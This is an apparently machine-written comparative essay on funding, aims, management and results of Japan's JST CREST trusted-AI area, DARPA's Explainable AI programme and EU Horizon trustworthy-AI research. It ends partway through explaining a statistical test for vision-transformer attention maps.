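# Japan's JST CREST programme on trustworthy AI compared with DARPA's Explainable AI programme and EU funding

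## The three programmes and their aims

Most AI systems in wide use today learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and even their builders often cannot tell why a system gave a particular answer. Between 2016 and 2020, public bodies in the United States, the European Union and Japan started programmes on this problem or on the broader question of when people should rely on such systems. The programmes differ in kind as well as in aim, which makes them a little hard to compare.

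The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding agency, gives grants to research teams through its CREST programme. It groups the teams into research areas, each led by a research supervisor, a senior academic who selects and guides the projects. In 2020 JST opened the area "Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems" (the Trusted Quality AI area), with Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics as supervisor. JST's *「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), the area's own report for its mid-term evaluation, lists twelve teams working on subjects as varied as surgical robots, music recommendation and fake video.

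The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US Department of Defense. Its earlier AI work included the 2003 CALO project, which led towards voice assistants such as Siri, and the 2004 Grand Challenge, which prepared the way for self-driving cars, according to TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). A DARPA program manager designs a programme, chooses its teams and directs them. David Gunning, the program manager for Explainable AI (XAI), asked for proposals in August 2016, and work began in May 2017.

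The EU funds research in nearly every field of science through Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and its successor, Horizon Europe (2021–2027). The European Commission publishes calls on set topics, and groups of universities, institutes and companies compete for the grants. Many of these calls include trustworthy AI, so the EU has no single counterpart to XAI or the CREST area. The policy documents behind the calls give the clearest account of the EU's aims for trustworthy AI.

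### Explainability, trustworthiness and trust

Suppose a doctor is reading a chest scan that an AI system has marked as probable cancer. Explainability is the extent to which the doctor can get understandable reasons for that output, such as which part of the scan influenced the result and what looked suspicious about it. Trustworthiness is whether the system has properties that would justify relying on it, such as being accurate, working on images from another hospital's scanner, and detecting cancers as reliably in women as in men. Trust is the doctor's willingness to act on the diagnosis, whether or not the system deserves it.

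A doctor's trust in a system can easily be higher or lower than its accuracy warrants. A plausible explanation may lead the doctor to trust a system that is wrong one time in five, while a cautious doctor may ignore a very accurate system that gives no reasons, and the patient may suffer as a result. An explanation helps when it raises the doctor's trust in good diagnoses and lowers it in bad ones, but it may do harm if it raises trust in both.

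Explainability is only one of the characteristics that can make a system trustworthy. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it alongside accuracy, privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, accountability and several others.

The Japanese programme's vocabulary is looser. Its key phrase, 信頼されるAI, literally means "AI that is trusted", which describes the user's attitude rather than a quality of the machine. JST translates the phrase as "trusted" in the English title of the CREST area and as "trustworthy" in the title of a sister area. Most of the research the phrase describes concerns trustworthiness.

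### Japan: from social principles to a research area

Japan's policy line began in March 2019, when the government's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) survey of ministries' AI guidelines, *関係府省庁におけるＡＩ関連指針・原則・ガイドライン等の策定状況* (2020), lists the principles under seven headings: human-centredness; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. On 11 June 2019 the council adopted a national plan, AI Strategy 2019. In the subtitle of the updated text, *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2020), the council promises AI for people, industry, regions and government.

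JST's Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS) surveys research fields and advises the government. In August 2019, Toshikazu Fukushima (福島) of CRDS gave a public talk on research trends for a human-centred AI society, titled *人間中心AI社会に向けた研究開発の潮流*. In the subtitle, Fukushima proposed making safe, high-quality AI a competitive strength for Japan. JST's own analysts had therefore already promoted the field when JST later described its importance.

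The science ministry, MEXT, turned the policy into a strategic objective, the kind of goal under which JST opens research areas. In MEXT's *Trusted AI*, the ministry traced the objective to both 2019 documents and then listed what was wrong with current technology. Deep learning needs a great deal of labelled training data. Its results are hard to explain, may be unfair, and can fail in cases the system has not met before. The data may be unreliable too, because people falsify it or spread fake information. MEXT set three targets:

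- new technologies that overcome the limits of current AI;
- technologies that ensure the reliability and safety of AI systems;
- technologies that ensure the reliability of data and support decision making and consensus building.

The third target goes well beyond what most engineers would call AI reliability, so the programme could include one team building software agents that moderate public debate and another that detects fabricated media.

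In *Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems*, JST repeated the three targets almost unchanged and added that it hoped to build a research community and raise the presence of Japanese research. Aizawa's statement of purpose in the 2025 report put people, as the ones who do the trusting, at the centre of AI research.

AI that can explain the grounds for its judgements was one of nine example topics JST gave when it invited proposals for the CREST programme. Others included learning without large labelled datasets, removing bias from data, and coping with unforeseen conditions. In the 2025 report, JST matched its teams to the nine topics and listed six under explanation, twice as many as under any other. The matching was retrospective, for JST's own evaluation, and a team could appear under several topics. Only one of the twelve project titles mentions explanation, that of Kentaro Inui's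 team, which set out to build AI that explains itself in language on the basis of knowledge and reasoning.

The 2025 report lists three JST programmes concerned with trust: the Trusted Quality AI area, its sister area under PRESTO, and a programme on digital trust in society. None of them is devoted to explainability, which suggests that JST treated explanation as a component of trusted AI. However, the list does not cover every CREST area, so JST may also have opened one for explainability alone.

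JST's PRESTO programme gives smaller grants to individual researchers. Its area *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI*, led by Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University, started in the same year as the CREST area and has the same strategic objective, but leans more towards theory. JST asked for new ways of formulating the problems, "rather than a simple extension of conventional AI technologies", and said current methods were weak in explainability, transparency, accountability and fairness.

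### DARPA: explanations for people who must act

DARPA presented the lack of explainability as a side effect of AI's success. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), the agency wrote that early AI systems reasoned in logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of those steps could serve as an explanation. But these systems cost too much to build and failed in real conditions, and the machine-learning methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to understand. DARPA saw a tension between performance and explainability, because deep learning tends to be the most accurate and the least explainable, and decision trees the reverse. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrated this for prospective bidders with a sketched graph, which was labelled "notional" and did not plot measurements.

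The aim was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" matters, since it allows for an explanation that leads a user to trust a system less. DARPA tied the aim to two kinds of task, both drawn from military work:

- **Data analytics.** A system sorts through video, images and other data and recommends items to an intelligence analyst. Some are false alarms. The analyst has to decide which to pursue, and needs to know why the system picked them.
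- **Autonomy.** A system learns by trial and error to carry out simulated missions, for instance as the pilot of a drone. An operator reviews its explanation of what it did and decides which missions to give it in future.

Explainable models were one of the programme's three research strands, and DARPA suggested several ways to build them. A team could alter a neural network so that it learned features people can name, or train a second network to explain its outputs in words. It could use a more readable type of model, such as a list of rules or a causal model. It could also leave the original system unchanged and fit a simpler model to its responses to many inputs.

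The second strand was the explanation interface, the part the user sees. DARPA required each team to build the model and interface together because it expected breakthroughs from the combination. It also wanted a dialogue in which users could question an explanation further. For the third strand, the psychology of explanation, a separate team would summarise what psychologists know and turn it into a computational model to predict which explanations would work.

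This last strand helps explain the programme's name. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of its interest in human psychology. They defined explainable AI as a system that conveys to a person its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it will behave in future.

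### The European Union: requirements first, research calls after

The EU's starting point was a set of norms. A High-Level Expert Group appointed by the Commission published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements:

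1. human agency and oversight;
2. technical robustness and safety;
3. privacy and data governance;
4. transparency;
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
6. societal and environmental well-being;
7. accountability.

Transparency covers explainability, traceability and the rule that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. The experts asked for explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned", so a patient and a radiologist might need different ones. In July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations in 2019, the group issued a self-assessment checklist for those who develop or deploy AI.

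Japan also has seven principles, which overlap with the European ones on privacy, security, fairness and transparency. Japan's headings include fair competition and innovation, which the European list lacks, while the European list includes the environment. Both governments also hoped for commercial advantage. Vice-President Andrus Ansip said in a Commission statement, reprinted in Digitalisation World's *Artificial intelligence*, that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe", and Fukushima had much the same hope for Japan.

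The guidelines were soon reflected in Horizon research. TAILOR, a network of AI research centres funded by Horizon 2020, devoted a handbook chapter to them, titled *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, and credited them with setting the stage for the field. An early Horizon Europe call, in 2021, was for work on verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency, which all correspond to items on the experts' list.

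The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after Horizon 2020 had ended, so the Act could influence only Horizon Europe's calls for proposals. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness legal requirements for high-risk systems. Horizon research on these properties can therefore be used for compliance, a purpose that neither DARPA nor JST had in mind.

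### Where the aims part ways

DARPA's intended user depends on a system's output and has to decide what to do with it. JST intended its AI for almost anyone. It wanted AI that people can use "widely and safely in society", and let each team choose its own users, such as doctors, students or citizens. The European guidelines also protect people who never use the system themselves, such as a patient whose scan it reads or a loan applicant it rejects.

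The programmes differ even more in how they judge success. For DARPA, an explanation succeeded if it helped someone. Gunning and Aha wrote that measuring an explanation's effectiveness requires experiments with people, and DARPA planned to compare users who received explanations with users who received partial ones or none. Evaluators would measure users' satisfaction, mental model of the system, task performance and appropriate trust. The European checklist is broader, but it is less strict because developers assess themselves.

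JST asked each team to supply its own definition of trusted AI and way of assessing it. Shinya Takamaeda's team, for example, took trust to mean privacy, fair access to the benefits, adaptation to changing conditions, and low energy use. This suited a varied group of projects but left the area without a common standard. In November 2023 the area's advisers said that some projects had not made clear what they meant by trusted AI. JST responded with group discussions in 2024, and reported that teams which had aimed only at reliability, in the sense of quality assurance, were moving towards trustworthiness. The same report also refers to making human trust the measure for AI research, which, taken literally, would be a poor measure because people can trust a bad system.

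In 2019, before the CREST area existed, JST fellow Takahiro Kawamura (川村) reviewed DARPA's XAI programme in *機械学習の説明可能性への取り組み*, a set of slides on explainability in machine learning. He observed that fairness was outside the programme's scope and that DARPA did not speak of quality assurance. He warned that his information was partial and that some of the views were his own.

Kawamura guessed that the reasoning behind both was that if a system gives its reasons, a person can judge whether it is working properly, and perhaps whether it is fair. This is plausible up to a point for quality assurance, but weaker for fairness, because unfairness usually shows only across many decisions. A doctor could read a good explanation of every scan and still not notice that the system misses more cancers in women. As Kawamura pointed out, learning algorithms generally minimise average error, so they can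 perform well overall but poorly for a minority.

Kawamura also wondered whether a psychological approach would come down to how far users could be made to feel that they understood. DARPA's plan partly addresses this, since it included task performance and the accuracy of the user's mental picture as well as satisfaction. The gap in quality assurance was to some extent a division of labour, as Kawamura noted that DARPA had another programme, Assured Autonomy, for keeping the behaviour of AI systems within set bounds. He attributed the emphasis on human decisions to the assumed military use, in which a person stays in charge.

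The Trusted Quality AI area covered both subjects that Kawamura found missing, though JST does not attribute the choice to his slides in its account. The area did not adopt DARPA's common test problems or separate team of psychologists. JST acknowledged that nobody had foreseen the rise of generative AI when the area began, and asked the teams to revisit their plans each year in light of it. DARPA's programme ended in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so its teams had no chance to do the same.

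## Money, duration and management in the programme records

DARPA planned XAI as a single four-year effort. In its 2016 call for proposals, it set a nominal start date of 1 May 2017 and gave teams 18 months to work on their own test problems, then 30 months to work on common ones. The programme kept roughly to this timetable. In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write that the programme was planned in 2015, began research in 2017 and ended in 2021.

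JST gave each CREST team longer, five and a half years, but staggered the starts over three annual rounds, so the whole area runs from October 2020 to March 2028. The first five teams were due to finish in March 2026, and the last three still have more than a year to go. Each Horizon consortium signs its own grant with its own dates, usually for three or four years.

### How teams got in

According to JST's 2025 report, 128 teams applied to the CREST programme, 31 were interviewed and 12 were selected, a success rate of 9%.

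| Round | Applications | Interviewed | Chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 12 | 5 | 12% |
| 2021 | 49 | 10 | 4 | 8% |
| 2022 | 38 | 9 | 3 | 8% |
| Total | 128 | 31 | 12 | 9% |

Aizawa, the research supervisor, chose the winning teams with the help of twelve advisers, ten from technical fields and two from law and ethics. Applicants had to supply their own definition of trust, set clear milestones and show that their team was the best one for the job. Teams had to include lawyers, philosophers or industrial users where the subject called for them. JST also encouraged younger researchers to try something ambitious. The leaders of all twelve winning teams came from universities or public research institutes.

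DARPA's selection was less open-ended. The agency told bidders it did not want research on related subjects, such as adapting systems to individual users, for its own sake. It also ruled out work that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". Bidders could first send a short abstract to find out whether DARPA was interested, and those it discouraged could still submit a full proposal.

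At a briefing for bidders in August 2016, DARPA said it expected 8 to 12 development teams and one team of psychologists. It chose 11 development teams and one psychology team, and named the development teams' leaders in a November 2017 update. Seven were universities, including Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and four were companies or research institutes, such as Raytheon BBN and SRI International. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition provided the psychology team, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. XAI and the CREST area each ended up with 12 research teams, which makes their budgets easier to compare.

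For each EU call, the Commission appoints outside experts to score the proposals, then funds the proposals in order of score until the money runs out. The experts do not stay on afterwards, and no one comparable to Aizawa or Gunning steers all the trustworthy-AI projects as a group.

In 2021 and 2022, JST also invited joint proposals from Japanese teams and partners funded by the French research agency ANR. It received eight and chose none. The 2022 call promised that the Japanese half of a joint team could receive the full CREST maximum, so money on the Japanese side was not the obstacle.

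This failure shows little, because the success rate in those two rounds was about 8%, and at that rate eight ordinary applications would all fail about half the time. The small number of applicants, only eight teams in two years, may be more significant. An approach to the US National Science Foundation, which began in June 2023, was also unsuccessful. Two CREST researchers attended an event for the foundation's AI institutes in 2024, but JST concluded that it would be difficult to find a suitable partner. The area did take part in annual workshops with ERCIM, a European consortium of computing institutes, from 2021 to 2024, but these did not commit either side to a joint project.

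### What the programmes cost

JST puts the total for the twelve CREST projects at 3,729 million yen, including payments still planned as of November 2024. The cap was 300 million yen per project in direct costs, which exclude the host institution's overheads. The largest project, Takayuki Ito's platform for online debate, comes to 387 million yen, and the smallest, Hisashi Kashima's work on collaboration between people and AI, to 288 million. Eight of the twelve are above the cap, presumably because JST increased some budgets later.

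JST does not state whether these totals include overheads, but they probably don't. Japanese public grants usually add 30% for overheads, which would bring a project at the 300 million yen cap to 390 million, and eleven of the twelve projects have totals close to 300 million.

The best evidence for XAI is the budget justification that DARPA prepares for Congress each year. *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) and *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) overlap by two years, so comparing them also shows how the plans changed.

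| US fiscal year | Budget document of February 2018 | Budget document of March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.090 million | not covered |
| 2018 | $18.446 million | $17.446 million |
| 2019 | $22.000 million (request) | $18.830 million |
| 2020 | not covered | $26.050 million (request) |

In the 2019 slides, Kawamura gave $26.05 million as XAI's budget for fiscal 2019. DARPA lists that sum as its request for fiscal 2020. The 2019 figure was $18.83 million, so the slides overstate XAI's budget for that year by more than a third. The error may have come from a news article on the fiscal 2020 budget, which is in Kawamura's reference list.

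DARPA may also have received less for 2020 than it requested, since it asked for $22 million for 2019 and ended up with about $3 million less. It justified the increase by the cost of integrating the new techniques into working systems and testing them on more problems.

XAI was the larger programme, even without its fiscal 2020 budget. DARPA budgeted $47.4 million for it in fiscal 2017 to 2019. The whole CREST area comes to $33.9 million over seven and a half years, at 110 yen to the dollar, roughly the average rate while XAI was running.

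However, the CREST area also includes robustness and quality assurance, which DARPA funded separately through Assured Autonomy. In the 2018 document, DARPA called that programme "an outgrowth" of XAI. A year later, it put Assured Autonomy's budget at $15.7 million for fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019. Together, the two American programmes had $33 million to $36 million a year. With all twelve teams working, the CREST area spends about $6 million a year at the same exchange rate.

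### Money per team per year

CREST's 3,729 million yen averages 311 million yen for each of its twelve teams. Over five and a half years, that is 56.5 million yen per team per year, or about $514,000 at 110 yen to the dollar.

DARPA told bidders in 2016 to expect $800,000 to $2 million per team per year, and Kawamura repeated this range in 2019. XAI's budget averaged $18.1 million a year in fiscal 2018 and 2019, or about $1.5 million for each of the twelve teams. This is probably a little high for a typical team, because the same budget line may also have paid for the evaluator, but it is well within the forecast range. On these figures, an XAI team had about three times as much money per year as a CREST team.

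Several things spoil the comparison, and most of them make the gap look wider than it was.

- **Indirect costs.** American contracts normally include overheads, while the CREST figure almost certainly leaves them out. Adding the usual 30% would raise a CREST team to about 73 million yen, or $668,000, and bring the ratio down from three to a little over two.
- **Salaries.** A Japanese university generally pays its own professors, so a CREST grant goes mostly on junior staff, equipment and running costs. A company such as Raytheon BBN charges the government for everyone's time. American salaries are also higher, so a dollar bought less research in Boston than in Nagoya.
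- **The exchange rate.** At 150 yen to the dollar, closer to the rate in 2024, a CREST team's budget falls to $377,000 a year and the ratio rises to four. But the team pays its staff in yen, and it did not lose a quarter of its researchers when the currency fell.
- **The size of the team.** PARC, a research company in California, shared its XAI award with Carnegie Mellon, Michigan, Edinburgh and the military academy at West Point. Even at $2 million a year, that would be an average of $400,000 per institution. Oregon State had no outside partners. CREST teams also consist of several groups, three in Masataka Goto's music project and four in Mahito Sugiyama's project on machine learning and symbolic reasoning.

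Consortium size complicates comparisons with EU grants even more. TAILOR, the Horizon 2020 network, received about €12 million, far more than any CREST team. But it had more than fifty partners, so the average share was under €240,000 for the whole project. Much of a network's work consists of meetings, exchanges and shared research plans, so comparing its grant with a laboratory team's is not very informative.

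Other Japanese funding included the PRESTO grants. Young members of CREST teams could also compete for extra funds through the AIP Challenge, and this area won more of those awards than any other between 2021 and 2024. NEDO, the funding agency under Japan's industry ministry, had a 13.85 billion yen AI programme from 2020 to 2024, nearly four times the size of the CREST area. Only part of it was for explainable AI, so including the full sum in Japan's total would be as misleading as leaving it out.

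DARPA seems to have given each team more money per year, perhaps about twice as much once overheads are included. The difference in how much research each team could carry out was probably smaller, but the records are not detailed enough to quantify it.

### Setting milestones

DARPA set the same milestones for every development team. Each had to demonstrate its system after six and twelve months and go through a first evaluation between months 14 and 16. Two more evaluations followed in the second phase, on problems the evaluator had defined with the teams' help. At the end, each team had to hand over its software, including the source code. The psychologists had separate milestones, starting with a draft summary of theories of explanation after six months and a final version after twelve.

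Between these dates, teams also had to send DARPA a monthly technical report on progress, spending and any problems. They attended three programme reviews in the first year and one in each of the next three years, and were to expect a visit from DARPA at least once a year.

JST let the teams write their own milestones. In the 2022 call, it asked applicants what they hoped to achieve in five and a half years and what they expected to have done by the mid-term evaluation at three years. It required clear milestones for selection because it had decided not to use stage gates, the points at which a funder decides whether a project may continue. By February 2025, nine of the twelve teams had completed their mid-term evaluation.

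In between, the CREST teams submit plans and reports, receive site visits, and meet together every May and November. After the autumn meeting, Aizawa interviews each team leader and passes on the advisers' comments, which the leader works into the next year's plan. The early meetings moved online because of the pandemic, and the advisers still conduct site visits online. At least two-thirds of them usually attend, and more than nine in ten take part in the mid-term evaluations.

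A Horizon consortium also proposes its own milestones, but they become part of the grant agreement, a contract that divides the work into packages and lists each deliverable with its due date. The Commission pays in instalments and checks the work against that list, usually with help from outside reviewers.

### Changing course and stopping

DARPA had the strongest powers to redirect or end a project. Under the XAI call, it offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" (a flexible kind of contract), but no grants. It reserved the right to accept only part of a proposal, to pay in increments, and to make later work an option to be decided on at the end of a phase. A team that did badly in the first 18 months could therefore lose its funding for the remaining 30 months.

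DARPA named 11 development teams in 2017, and Kawamura still counted 11 in 2019, after the first phase was due to end. This suggests that DARPA had not used its power to cut teams by then, although Kawamura took much of his material from DARPA's own slides and may have repeated an older count.

JST expected teams to have trouble hiring, partly because of the pay and conditions they could offer, so it fixed each team's budget at the start and spread it over the full term. Aizawa held back only 15.92 million yen for the whole area, less than 0.5% of the total. To give a team more, she ranked the requests and applied to CREST's central budget review, which takes place about three times a year. This brought in 111.2 million yen over four years. By JST's own assessment, the increases were a major incentive for the teams, although they came to only about 3% of the area's budget. They show how Aizawa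 could influence the research by rewarding promising work instead of threatening to cut the rest.

After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, Kentaro Inui's team added a new line of research on how large language models store knowledge and reason. Ito's team rebuilt parts of its debating agents to take advantage of much better dialogue, and Kashima's team began to treat a language model as the partner people would work with. JST describes its response as agile. The changes were certainly substantial for projects already under way, but the teams had time to make them because their projects ran for five and a half years. An XAI team that changed direction in a similar way halfway through would still have had to tackle the common test problems on schedule.

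A drawback of the looser arrangement was weak links between projects and, in some cases, between groups within the same project, which the advisers complained about at the November 2023 meeting. Unlike DARPA in its second phase, JST had no common test problems to draw the teams together. Instead, it added the group discussions to its meetings and replaced one-way progress reports with poster sessions. Better meetings are a doubtful substitute for a common test, though such a test might have made little sense for projects as far apart as surgery and music.

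Horizon falls between the two. A consortium can change its plan, but significant changes require a formal amendment to the grant agreement, which can be slow with dozens of partners. The Commission can reduce, suspend or terminate a grant if the partners fail to do what they promised. It has much less scope to end a project that meets its obligations but has become outdated.

### What the funders opened next

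JST added no new teams to the Trusted Quality AI area after 2022. In 2025 it opened another CREST area, on the coexistence of people and AI, so its support for the subject will continue after the last of the twelve projects ends. In its February 2025 report, JST had argued that AI research was becoming too varied for any single area to cover and that future strategic objectives should do more to coordinate several areas.

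DARPA began moving on before XAI ended. Assured Autonomy was under way in fiscal 2018, and later programmes have continued in the same direction. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, announced in 2022, combines neural networks with explicit logic to make systems easier to verify. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, funds research into mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. Both focus more on trustworthiness than on explanations for users, which brings DARPA closer to the subjects JST chose in 2020. The EU has had less need for a successor programme because Horizon Europe runs until 2027 and the Commission can add new topics with each work programme.

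## What the programmes tested and produced

DARPA asked its teams to test their explanations on people. JST relied mainly on senior academics to review each CREST project, although some CREST teams also ran experiments with people. As a result, the DARPA programme's best-known findings are about how users behaved, while most of CREST's results are new methods and software.

### DARPA's user studies

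About 12,700 people took part in XAI's studies, according to the 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the tasks, in person or over Zoom. The other 10,800 worked alone on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for small payments. Few of them can have been intelligence analysts or drone operators, so the results may not carry over to the users DARPA had in mind. Even so, the amount of testing was unusual for the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later reported that researchers often don't test explainable AI on people at all.

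The evaluations covered how accurate the AI system was, how well the explanation software worked and how the explanations affected users. DARPA dropped its plan for common test problems because it expected to learn more from a variety of approaches in many settings. In this respect, XAI was closer to the CREST area than its original plan suggested.

The teams did not work on common problems, so the evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory needed another way to compare them. Eric Vorm's group there built a system for scoring the design of each user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A well-designed study could score highly even if the explanation it tested had helped no one. The system probably improved the experiments, but evaluators could not use it to rank the teams' explanations.

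### When explanations helped

The main findings appear in Matt Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the program manager who succeeded Gunning in 2019. Users preferred AI systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. This is weak evidence of success, since people may like an explanation that teaches them nothing. Turek's other findings are more useful:

- An explanation improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need it.
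- Explanations helped more when the AI system was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse.

The second finding best fits DARPA's aim of appropriate trust, because users most need help when they should overrule the system. But Turek gave no effect sizes for any of the findings, so it is hard to know how much difference the explanations made.

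One study involved radiologists, who are much closer to real users than online workers are. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that looks for a collapsed lung in chest images and explains its answer by showing similar training images, chosen to best teach the user how the system decides. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. They had evidently learned something about the algorithm, but that helps a patient only if the doctor can also tell when the algorithm is wrong.

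The company Charles River Analytics gave people a stronger reason to learn when to rely on an AI system. Its team recruited players with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft 2, a strategy video game, and built a small game inside it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the game, in which two groups of five marines defend a base against three attackers at a time. The player can control both groups or hand one to an AI agent. Each surviving marine earns 20 points and the condition of the supply depot earns up to 100, so the maximum score per round is 300.

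The team designed the game so that the agent helped players in some situations and hindered them in others. Players first did the whole task themselves, then could choose to use the agent, and finally used it after receiving explanations. The explanations showed which conditions had led to each of the agent's actions, such as the number of enemies in one half of the map, and the agent's estimate of how well it would do.

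Druce and colleagues found that the players' understanding of the agent and their scores improved after the explanations, but found no significant improvement without them. Practice may account for part of the gain, since the explanations came last, but the lack of significant improvement in the earlier rounds makes this less likely. The explanations also had to correct what the team called "fantastically wrong mental models", because players expected the agent to behave like the computer opponents in commercial games.

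Another XAI team, at Oregon State, gave some participants a structured procedure for reviewing an agent's decisions. These participants found more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning, and raised fewer false alarms, than those without the procedure. Part of the benefit of an explanation may therefore come from how people use it.

### An agent with nothing to explain

Before working on StarCraft, the Charles River team trained an agent to play Amidar, a 1980s Atari game, about as well as a person. The agent seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the explanation software could not produce sensible reasons for its moves. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent rather than the software.

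Researchers removed enemies from the game, moved the player to other parts of the board, and marked some areas as already visited. A competent player should have coped with these changes, but the agent's score fell sharply each time. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy. Druce and colleagues compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script calls for it, but would not know what to do in any other scene.

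Other training methods did somewhat better. After training on 10,000 versions of a game called CoinRun, an agent using the common method PPO coped with 90% of new versions, compared with 80% for an agent using DQN, the method behind the Amidar player. All the methods the team tried were prone to the problem to some degree. This finding concerns robustness, a research topic for CREST and for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, but XAI researchers came across it while looking for explanations.

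XAI also gave some reason to doubt the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that DARPA had assumed in 2016. The team at Berkeley developed Guided Zoom, which checks whether the parts of an image behind a decision resemble the evidence the system relied on in training. If they don't, it can correct the answer. Turek reported that it raised classification accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% for bird species, 86.9% to 88.3% for dogs, and 87.5% to 88.9% for aircraft. These gains are modest, but under the assumed trade-off, accuracy should have fallen. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues added that explainability may not improve performance in every case.

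### What DARPA did not achieve

The psychology team never built the computational model that DARPA wanted, which Gunning, Vorm and colleagues admit proved "a bridge too far". Instead, it produced descriptive models that helped the developers design their experiments. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the papers that the team's members wrote. One from 2023 is about how rigorous tests of people working with AI need to be, so that question was evidently still open two years after the programme ended.

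The retrospective also concedes that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that the field still lacks well-established measures of whether an explanation works. The second admission is more serious, because the programme had set out to measure this. People who had run or evaluated XAI wrote the retrospective. They had little reason to exaggerate the programme's failures, so these admissions are probably more reliable than their praise.

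DARPA collected the teams' code, papers and reports on a public website, the XAI Toolkit. The software had uses beyond helping ordinary users. For example, Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears. Turek reported that a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020 working alone.

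### What the CREST teams produced

JST's evaluators rated the Trusted Quality AI area "excellent" (優れている) in JST's *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣ 研究領域中間評価報告書*, the report of the area's mid-term evaluation. They based the verdict on the quality of the research and its management, and counted the teams' output:

| Output | International | Domestic |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed papers | 530 | 46 |
| Invited talks | 103 | 196 |
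| Patent applications | 2 | 4 |

The teams had also won 128 awards, held 151 workshops and appeared in 456 news items and press releases. Two projects, Masataka Goto's on music and Isao Echizen's on fake media, account for 432 of the 456 media items. JST's 2025 self-report lists 172 refereed papers from Echizen's team, about 30% of the area's total if the two counts cover the same period. The three teams chosen in 2022 had much less time to publish.

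Almost every team has released software or data. Echizen's team also licensed SYNTHETIQ VISION, a program that detects AI-generated faces in images and video, to several Japanese companies. According to JST, this led to the first service of its kind in Japan. The licences are good evidence that the program meets a need, but they don't show how accurate it is, particularly on fakes made with newer methods.

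Some CREST teams studied people. Takayuki Ito's team ran four experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, with 20 to 200 participants each, in which software agents joined online discussions. JST reports that ethnic prejudice and anxiety between groups fell when the agents facilitated the discussion and rose when they did not. Kentaro Inui's team found that a surprising number of people avoid fact-checks of false claims they already believe. This is a problem for any programme that hopes to build well-founded trust through better explanations, since users have to be willing to read them.

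### A test for what an AI system looks at

Ichiro Takeuchi's team studied whether patterns found by AI systems are real. One of its results concerns vision transformers, neural networks that cut an image into patches and calculate an attention weight for each one. Researchers often display these weights as an attention map, which highlights the areas with the highest weights. A doctor might take a highlighted area in a brain scan as evidence of a tumour, but the map can highlight an area in a healthy brain too.

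Testing whether the highlighted area differs from the rest of the scan, for instance in average brightness, can mislead because the network chose the area using the same scan. A common cut-off for statistical significance is 1.96 standard deviations. In an image of 100 patches of pure noise, a patch picked in advance has a 2.5% chance of being brighter than average by more than that, while the brightest patch has a 92% chance. Testing the brightest patch as if it had been chosen beforehand will therefore nearly always give a "significant" result.

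The team presented its solution at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats a scan as a true image plus normally distributed random noise with a known spread. The null hypothesis is that the true average brightness is the same inside and outside the highlighted area. The test statistic, *z*, is the observed difference in brightness divided by its standard deviation.

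An ordinary test compares *z* with everything that noise could produce. Selective inference, the method Takeuchi's team uses, compares it only with noise that would have led the network to highlight the same area. The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep everything in the scan fixed except the difference in brightness between the two areas. The possible scans now differ only in the value of *z*.
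2. Run the network on scans with many different values of *z*, and note the set of values, *S*, for which it highlights the same area as in the real scan.
3. Calculate the p-value from that set alone: *p* = P(|*Z*| > |*z*|, given that *Z* is in *S*), where *Z* follows a standard normal distribution.

Suppose *z* is 3. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.003, which would normally be strong evidence. But if the network highlights this area only when *z* is above 2.8, the p-value should be the chance that a value above 2.8 is also above 3. That chance is about 53%, so the result is unremarkable.

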